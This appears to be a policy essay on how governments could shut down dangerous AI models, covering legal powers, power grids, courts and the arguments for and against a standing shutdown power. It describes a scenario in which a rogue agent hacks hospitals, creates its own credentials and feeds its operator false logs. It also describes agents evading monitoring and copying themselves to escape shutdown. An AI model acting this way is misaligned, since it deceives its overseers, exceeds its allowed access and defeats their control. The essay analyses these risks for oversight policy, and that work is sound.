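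| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force networks to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection can defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
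| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines on, or the system uses computers abroad |

The first two steps already show signs of trouble. According to the paper, agents may have been able to get around monitoring in tests, and agents have obtained and used credentials that their operators did not know about.

Several safeguards could also fail at once. If four safeguards each failed one time in ten, independently, all four would fail only once in 10,000 cases. But a capable AI system could cause the failures itself, for instance by sending false monitoring data to its operators while persuading an executive to wait. Colgan and colleagues therefore treat simultaneous failure as something a hostile system would try to cause.

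### An agent in a rented data centre

The paper's example of the problem is a moderately capable system running on hardware that officials can identify. In an emergency extreme enough to threaten civilisation, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In the scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

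The developer can't shut the agent down, because it controls neither the adapted model nor the hardware. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials, because nobody has a complete list of them. The data centre's operator could still switch off the machines, and most operators probably would if they learned that a customer's agent was attacking hospitals. But an operator might doubt the evidence or fear that the customer would sue.

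If the operator did not act, officials might consider cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues identify five problems that could undermine an order to do so, including the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

Finding the agent is hard because the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it. A powerful system may also be spread across many machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that a company could turn off individual servers, but there is "no single plug to pull".

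Even a correct address may not help for long. Some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an agent that can re-establish itself faster than officials can find it and issue an order. If officials take five hours and the agent takes one, they will shut down a machine the agent no longer depends on.

### Backup power

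When a data centre loses grid power, batteries take over almost instantly. Generators start soon afterwards and can run for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running.

Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, has had several incidents of this kind. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* describes a transmission line failure there in July 2024 that involved about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear power station. In summer 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, which would have given an agent that still had an internet connection plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere.

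A data centre's backup generators usually belong to its operator, so ordering the utility to cut power would not by itself stop the machines. An operator willing to turn off its generators could instead switch off only the machines running the agent and spare its other customers. Cutting grid power is therefore useful mainly when a site has no working backup, or when officials can also stop fuel deliveries to an operator that refuses to cooperate.

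Some new data centres will not need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two gas-powered sites under development in West Texas, one of 7.6 gigawatts for Amazon and one of about 2 gigawatts for Microsoft. A utility would have nothing to disconnect at such a site. Officials could try to cut off the gas, but the site might have another source of power. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia kept running on diesel generators when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026.

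A sudden disconnection can also affect people far from the data centre. 404 Media reported that in July 2026 the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago after a data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that connects 13 states. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) calls for stricter reliability rules after Virginia's grid lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand. Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, so a utility ordered to cut off a very large site would need to coordinate with power stations first. A small rented facility like the one in the scenario would cause far less disruption.

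### Who could order a utility, network or host to act

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for the possibility that activity inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can give orders to utilities during a war or an emergency caused by a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes", which might include a rogue AI. But the Act provides for orders to connect facilities and to generate, deliver or transmit electricity. It does not mention disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing.

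Recent administrations have mostly used these powers to keep electricity flowing. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump directed the department to use powers designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to prevent utilities from retiring old coal plants. An order in October 2026 came closer to a disconnection, allowing a distributor to direct large customers onto backup power if necessary to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). But that order would take a data centre off the grid while leaving its computers on.

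Even the rules for ordinary power shortages are in dispute. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that, in the same month, federal regulators rejected a plan to give data centres more responsibility during shortages.

Another part of the Federal Power Act deals with attacks on the grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order emergency measures for up to 15 days at a time. The government might be able to use this power in the paper's scenario, because the agent has broken into utilities. It would have to show that the agent threatened the grid's reliability and that cutting off the data centre would protect the grid. The power would be of little use if the agent attacked only hospitals.

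Officials would find it no easier to cut a data centre's network connections. Section 706 of the Communications Act requires the president to proclaim at least a threat of war before closing wire communications. A data centre may also have connections from several carriers and private links to other sites. If officials miss one of these connections, the agent may be slower but will still be online.

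Officials could try using the same export controls and sanctions against a cloud host that they might use against a provider. These have the same weakness here, because they are meant for dealings with foreigners. If an American firm has rented the machines from an American host, neither law clearly allows the government to have them switched off.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if companies will not act voluntarily. A judge can order one without finding that there is a war or an electricity shortage, and a single case can include both the firm that runs the agent and the company that hosts it. The judge can also order the operator to switch off particular machines, which is much more precise than cutting power to the building.

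American courts have handled similar requests. In October 2020, a federal court in Virginia allowed Microsoft and its partners to disable servers that controlled Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Trickbot's operators began setting up replacement servers within days, and Microsoft had to pursue those too. An AI agent might replace its servers faster. According to Heatmap, the paper warns that an agent could copy itself while officials were still trying to get a court order and have the site disconnected.

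### What the shutdown proposals miss

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act has this problem, at least in its 13 July draft. According to DW, the bill would have the AI company disable or slow down its own system.

In the paper's scenario, that company is the developer, which has no control over the agent. The firm running the agent would probably earn less than $500 million a year from AI, so the draft would not cover it. The data centre's operator rents out capacity and does not offer the model, so the draft would probably not cover it either. The Department of Homeland Security could therefore send an order to the developer but not to anyone able to carry it out.

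California's expert panel recommended a power to act when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. That power might not work here either, because the company believes the false logs and so has not refused anything.

Congress could close much of this gap by letting the secretary give orders to whoever controls the hardware, regardless of their revenue. These operators would also need protection from lawsuits by customers whose machines they switched off. This power would affect many companies that have never built or sold an AI model, so Congress might reasonably limit it to cases where the provider and the deployer cannot or will not act.

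### Models that anyone can download

A government cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It could forbid people to use those copies, but it would have to find each one to enforce the ban.

Orders to hosts could still reduce use of the model considerably. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. Just holding it in memory would require seven chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own such equipment, so most would have to rent it or pay a company that already runs the model.

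A cloud company can easily remove a model from its catalogue. Preventing customers from loading the same model onto rented machines is much harder, because the company does not normally inspect what they run, and a customer could defeat a fingerprint check by changing the weights slightly.

Open-weight models also limit how much time a government can gain by restricting a closed one, because another developer may later release an open model that is just as capable.

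The time open models take to catch up with a closed model starts when the closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability, which may be well before officials act. If officials restrict a model two months after its release and open models are three months behind, the public could download something comparable about one month after the restriction. With a six-month lag, it would be about four months.

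The time gained also depends on which ability is dangerous, because an open model may catch up sooner in one ability than in another. Restricting the closed model could lengthen the time open models need to catch up if their developers had been training them on its answers.

A few extra months can be valuable if organisations use them to repair their own systems, as the companies in Project Glasswing did. The extra time would help less against a danger that a software update cannot fix, such as advice on making a biological weapon.

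This argument about time applies to misuse, not to an agent that is out of control. If such an agent is breaking into hospitals, stopping it is worthwhile even if a comparable model is available for download, because the comparable model is not carrying out the attacks.

### Servers and providers abroad

A government has the most influence over companies based in its own country, wherever their servers are. An American court can order an American provider to stop a model on its machines in Ireland, because the provider can do so from California. The provider may still need help if an Irish company operates the machines.

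A government has far less influence when both the provider and the servers are abroad. If criminals were attacking French hospitals with a model that a Chinese company ran in China, blocking it in France would not stop criminals elsewhere from using it. To stop the model, France would have to persuade the company or the Chinese government.

Cybercrime agreements offer limited help. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on the subject, must each have a contact point available at all hours for urgent requests, but these contacts mainly help investigators preserve and share electronic evidence. The treaty does not require a member to shut down an AI model at another member's request, and neither China nor Russia has joined.

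Checking that a foreign company has complied may be just as difficult. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A Chinese provider willing to prove it had stopped a model might therefore need its government's permission to hand over its logs.

The United States and China may now have a way to discuss such an emergency. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An American official could use the channel to report that a model on Chinese servers was attacking hospitals and ask China to stop it. China could say whether it knew about the attack. Its answer would matter because participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises could not settle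 on a response until they knew who was responsible.

But a channel does not oblige either government to act, and the two may disagree about whether an incident is an accident, a crime or a deliberate attack. They are most likely to cooperate when both countries are in danger, for instance because an agent is spreading through networks in both.

### Global options against a rogue AI

Once an AI system has spread across many countries, orders to individual companies may no longer be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for RAND, considers three last resorts against a system that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose them because one actor could in principle carry them out quickly, without an international agreement.

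One option for stopping a rogue system is to detonate a nuclear weapon far above the ground, producing a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Another is to shut down the internet worldwide. A third is to deploy a specialised "tool AI" against the system.

None of the three is a reliable solution, according to Deep News' summary of the study, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). All three involve great uncertainty, the risk of catastrophic harm to bystanders, and serious practical obstacles.

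An electromagnetic pulse could disable power grids and hospitals but leave copies of the AI system running on protected machines or outside the affected area. Shutting down the internet would require action across tens of thousands of separately run networks. It would also cut off communications that emergency services needed for the response, and the AI system would keep running on any machine that still had power.

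A tool AI might do less damage, but its developers would have to be confident that it could defeat the rogue system without becoming dangerous itself. They would also need to build and test it beforehand, since there might be no time once the rogue system had spread.

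## Arguments for and against a standing power to order shutdown

A standing power is one that a legislature creates before anyone needs it. The case for giving governments such a power over AI models rests on four premises: some dangers appear only after release, providers may be slow to act because stopping is costly, early action prevents harm that later action cannot, and improvised powers are worse than planned ones. Opponents dispute some of these premises, but they worry most about how officials would use the power when there is no catastrophe.

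Politicians outside the United States also disagree about a shutdown power. On 3 September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, reported that members of Britain's House of Lords had called for a power to switch off the most capable systems, describing it as a "vital safety net". By 14 September the government had rejected such calls, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

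### Dangers that appear after release

The Fable 5 case is good evidence for this premise. The model was tested before release, but two days after the launch Amazon was warning officials about a way around the model's safeguards.

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, also cites a test by the US Government Accountability Office. In November, the office described how its investigators, posing as attackers, got four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to produce usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours.

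Opponents of a shutdown power accept that models have dangerous faults but propose other remedies. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls for mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, also favours rigorous testing, along with more resilient infrastructure.

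The investigators' results partly support the opponents, because a tester could have spent the same 12 hours before release. Better testing would reduce the need for a shutdown power but not replace it, because no amount of testing will find every fault and a government needs some response to the ones that testers miss.

### Providers' reasons to delay

A provider that withdraws a model loses sales at once, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on others. Colgan and colleagues write that commercial incentives push companies to put advances ahead of safeguards. Kornbluh argues that self-regulation has already failed. She points out that Anthropic warned investors it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" and still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Progressive (2026), an American political magazine, objects that the safety frameworks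 that twelve leading companies published in 2025 had no public input or democratic mandate.

The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes the opposite case. Liability, competition and reputation constrain private companies, imperfectly but meaningfully, whereas governments that act to prevent a catastrophe get much weaker feedback when they are wrong. If officials shut down a harmless model, they can always claim that they prevented a disaster.

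Liability is a poor deterrent to very large harms, however, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. The threat to a company's reputation is a weaker deterrent when customers cannot see what went wrong, and they may never learn which model a criminal used.

Providers have behaved better than their incentives might suggest. OpenAI began rolling back its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after finishing its release, without being ordered to, and Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours. But OpenAI had an easy remedy, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties, so both cases are weak evidence of whether a company would voluntarily give up its most profitable model for a month on disputed evidence.

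### When early action is worth its cost

The Progressive warns that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself" until it is too late. Duncan (2026) draws on nearly four decades in national security in *Hold Fast* to argue that, in emergencies in general, some decisions cannot wait for a slow process. But a shutdown has drawbacks, and officials would have to decide how much evidence justifies one.

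A simple rule helps here. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *H* the harm it would do, *C* the cost of stopping the model, and *e* the share of the harm that stopping would avert. If officials do nothing, the expected loss is *pH*. If they stop the model, they pay *C* for certain and still suffer whatever harm the shutdown fails to avert, so the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. Stopping is the better choice when

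*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 billion and, if the threat is real, avert half of a $100 billion harm. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance that the threat is real is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2 per cent. Officials should therefore order the shutdown even if they think there is only a 3 per cent chance that the threat is real.

The threshold rises the longer officials take, because in the meantime an agent may copy itself or criminals may finish their attack. The table assumes that an immediate shutdown would avert half the harm and that this share halves with every six hours of delay. It covers two services, one that would cost $1 billion to stop and another that would cost $10 billion because many more hospitals and businesses depend on it. The 4-hour and 20-hour delays are those of the prepared and unprepared governments in the hospital example.

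| Delay | Share of harm averted | Threshold if stopping costs $1 billion | Threshold if stopping costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 31% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | 8% | 80% |
| 20 hours | 5% | 20% | Not worth stopping |

After about 34 hours, shutting down either service would do more harm than it prevented, even if everyone was by then certain the threat was real. The rate of decline is invented, but the calculation shows why supporters care so much about preparation. A government that can act in 4 hours needs far less certainty than one that takes 20. A government also needs less certainty if hospitals can manage without the model, because stopping it then does less harm.

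The calculation compares stopping now with never stopping, but officials can also wait for better evidence. Whether they should depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose they put the probability of a slower-moving threat at 5 per cent, and one more day of investigation would show whether it is real. Stopping the $1 billion service now has an expected loss of $3.5 billion. If the share of harm they could avert fell only from 50 to 40 per cent during that day, waiting would reduce the expected loss to $3.05 billion. If it fell to 25 per cent, waiting would increase the loss to $3.8 billion. The premise that early action prevents more harm therefore holds for only some threats.

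The July draft of the AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after a covered incident has occurred, so the government would lose some of the advantage of acting early. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, praises the bill, though, for letting the government act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm".

### What the threshold leaves out

A milder measure may be better than a shutdown even when the probability is above the threshold. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that would halt the incident, because broader ones tend to cause more collateral damage. Suppose that restricting the model's hacking abilities would cost $100 million and avert 40 per cent of the harm, while a full shutdown would cost $1 billion and avert 50 per cent. The restriction is worthwhile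 above a probability of 0.25 per cent. The shutdown is better than the restriction only above 9 per cent, because it costs $900 million more and averts only another 10 per cent of the harm.

A low threshold also means many false alarms. If officials issued 50 orders, each when the probability of harm was exactly 2 per cent, they would on average be wrong 49 times. The country would break even, because the orders would cost $50 billion and avert $50 billion of harm, but the government would probably lose public support long before the fiftieth order. Customers might also move to foreign or open-weight models that officials could not stop.

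The rule gives little protection when somebody predicts an enormous harm. If the predicted harm is $100 trillion, the threshold for the $1 billion service falls to 0.002 per cent, and almost any suspicion would justify an order. New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that fear can lead democracies to use emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that the damage remains after the fear has passed. A law therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence that applies however large the predicted harm is.

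Someone also has to estimate the probability. The provider has a reason to underestimate it, while officials may fear blame for a missed attack more than for a mistaken order. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* points out that a shutdown power works only if somebody can identify in real time when a model has crossed the threshold for using it. The rule also applies only to individual orders, while critics worry about what happens to free speech and fair treatment once officials have the power at all.

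### Planned and improvised powers

Both sides cite the June order against Anthropic. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu demands "clear authority and process". Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent framework for when to use it, in an essay summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

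Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with purpose-built emergency powers and proportionate remedies. He argues that even if the government was right about the danger in June, it had no trusted way to check one company's claims against another's.

According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, leading companies' safety policies already set out tiers of protective measures, matched to the dangerous abilities that tests reveal. The paper suggests that China could use the same approach for the prevention and warning phases of its emergency plans.

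A standing power would be easier to use than improvised ones, so officials may use it more often. It also would not automatically replace them. Officials who could not meet the conditions of a new shutdown law might send another export-control letter instead. Congress could prevent this by making the new law the only way to restrict, on safety grounds, an American model already in public use. Critics of a standing power would gain something from that limit, since the government has already shown that it can take a model offline without a new statute.

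### Emergency powers that become routine

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, published two essays on these dangers in October 2026. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fears of catastrophic AI risk could make it normal for state and federal officials to use emergency powers before any emergency has happened. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

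American history gives some support to Frazier's worry. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than four decades. *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a chapter by two law professors, who argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" that presidents can use at will. *Justice Gorsuch on Abuse of Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) reports that Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has complained of a situation in which "everything is an emergency".

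The usual safeguard is an expiry date. The Cato Institute has proposed that emergency declarations lapse within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress vote again each year on any extension. Somin and his co-author Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer judicial review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026).

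A 20-day limit would have made no difference in June, because Commerce lifted its order after 18 days. An order to stop a model needs a limit of a few days. Expiry would also restrain officials much better if a court or legislature had to approve each renewal. India's internet suspensions expire after 15 days, but the government that ordered one can issue another.

Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos defend some uses of emergency powers and propose a test for courts to judge emergency measures. Replying to critics on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, they limit the test to stable democracies where judges actively review such measures and the measures have clear end dates. Their critics, Schmidt and Kimbrell, accuse them in *Unlawful Actions for Good* of excusing unlawful presidential action when it serves good ends. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least make a shutdown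 order lawful, but the July draft would not meet Chachko and Linos's condition of a clear end date.

### Punishing disfavoured companies

A government could use a shutdown power to inflict serious harm on a company that had annoyed it. This is plausible, since a federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, call the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and at worst unconstitutional.

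CyberScoop's article objects that the AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen, 2026) adds that the word "cybersecurity" can substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. An official who wanted to punish a provider could probably find some security flaw to justify doing so, because every large model has flaws.

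Rasser proposes an agency protected from both political pressure and capture by industry. He argues that without one, the government depended on companies' unverified claims in June, which is itself a form of capture. But Kornbluh, who also favours an expert agency, notes that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. A president determined to punish a company could therefore replace an agency head who refused to help.

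Kornbluh would write specific duties and deadlines into the law, with default rules that apply automatically if officials miss a deadline, which would leave less room for favouritism. Congress could also require officials to test comparable models for the same fault and explain in writing why only one of them needed an order. Under that requirement, Commerce would have had to respond to Anthropic's statement in June that eight other models could reproduce the attack demonstration. Officials could still retaliate against a company, but a judge could check their orders against these requirements.

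### Speech and due process

Londono's concern about expression raises a hard constitutional question, because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before a court has found it unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that censors who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the Constitution did not protect it.

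Nobody yet knows how far this protection extends to a model's answers. A provider would argue that the answers are speech, and its customers could add that they have a right to receive information and that they use the model in their own writing. The government would reply that it was stopping hackers from breaking into hospitals' systems, regardless of the ideas the model expressed. That reply is strong when an order blocks attack code but much weaker when it shuts down the whole model, since most uses of the model are unrelated to hacking. A narrow order is therefore more likely to survive in court, as well as less disruptive.

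Due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, is easier to satisfy in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed federal inspectors to shut down a dangerous mine immediately and hear the owner's objections afterwards. The mining law gave inspectors specific criteria, required requests for temporary relief to be answered within five days, and ended a shutdown after 30 days unless there had been a hearing.

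The July draft of the AI Kill Switch Act also gives officials five days to answer a company's petition, so it might well satisfy the standard for mines. It is less likely to satisfy the standard for speech, because the company has to start the court case and the model can stay offline while the court decides. The draft gives customers who lose the model no procedure of their own.

### The control channel as a target

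CyberScoop's article calls a mandatory shutdown control a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The article's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access to them. Researchers found a serious flaw in the access mechanism the following year. The Washington Examiner's article likewise predicts new dangers for critical infrastructure.

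The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair. CyberScoop's article concedes that the chip threatened the secrecy of communications, whereas a shutdown control threatens the availability of a service. The chip also gave the government its own access to communications, while under the July draft officials would send an order to the provider, whose staff would carry it out. Providers can already withdraw their models, so an attacker who takes over a provider's systems can do the same.

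A new law could still make such an attack worse. A control that quickly stops a model on every cloud host is as useful to a saboteur as to the government, and more hospitals and power companies will depend on models in future. Signed orders, call-backs and a rule that two employees must approve a shutdown would protect well against forged orders. They would protect less against corrupt employees or an AI system that had already compromised the provider's computers, so customers would still need a fallback.

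The same article predicts that foreign governments will hesitate to use American AI if Washington can switch it off. That is a real drawback, but foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June without any such law. A statute with narrow triggers and a quick appeal might reassure them more than the present situation.

### Incident reports and lost defensive tools

Providers may report fewer problems if a report can lead to a shutdown. The July draft includes fines for failing to report, but a fine works only if somebody discovers the omission. Providers could also avoid learning about problems by looking less carefully.

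The draft's exemption for testing reduces that temptation, but CyberScoop's article criticizes it for also excluding the kind of incident that prompted the bill. Congress could instead allow test results to lead to a restriction, but not to a fine if the company reported them promptly. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Exposing a company that reported nothing would still require employees and outside auditors.

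Security teams are among the people who lose most from a shutdown. The companies in Project Glasswing used the class of model that includes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to repair their own systems, although TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* is too narrow in describing the two as cybersecurity models. The companies lost Mythos 5 for two weeks in June. Under the threshold, taking tools away from defenders adds to the harm of stopping a model and may reduce the harm that stopping it prevents.

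A list of approved defenders solves much of this problem when the danger comes from misuse, as long as officials can quickly add people they overlooked, such as volunteers who maintain free software.

### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and opponents of a standing shutdown power both distrust the officials who would hold it. Kornbluh accuses the Trump administration of promising AI companies impunity, so she worries that officials will do nothing, while the Cato authors worry that they will do too much. Duncan suggests asking candidates whether they would accept the same rule with the other party in power. Supporters should be willing to let a hostile administration use the power, and opponents should be willing to rely on a friendly company's judgment in a crisis.

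They also disagree about how likely fast-moving harm is. Kornbluh cites Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months. In *Beware of panic policies*, Frazier (2026) argues that lawmakers should resist acting quickly when panic is highest. A survey that Frazier and Lisa Klaassen cite found that about six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, but it measures public worry rather than the likelihood of harm. Better evidence would come from measuring, in incidents and tests, how quickly an attack or an escaped agent spreads and how much harm stopping the model at each hour would have prevented.

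Whether a judge should review an order before or after it takes effect depends partly on how fast the harm grows. If the harm doubles in hours, waiting a day for a hearing could do more damage than a mistaken shutdown. If it builds over weeks, there is time to hear the provider first. A law could allow for both cases by requiring a judge's approval beforehand unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the order.

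American wiretap law offers a useful model for urgent cases. In certain emergencies, investigators can start listening without a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses. A shutdown law could likewise let officials stop a model immediately, with the order lapsing after 48 hours unless they had applied to a court and shown their evidence. If the officials were wrong, the provider would lose two days of service, compared with the 18 days Anthropic lost in June without ever getting a ruling.
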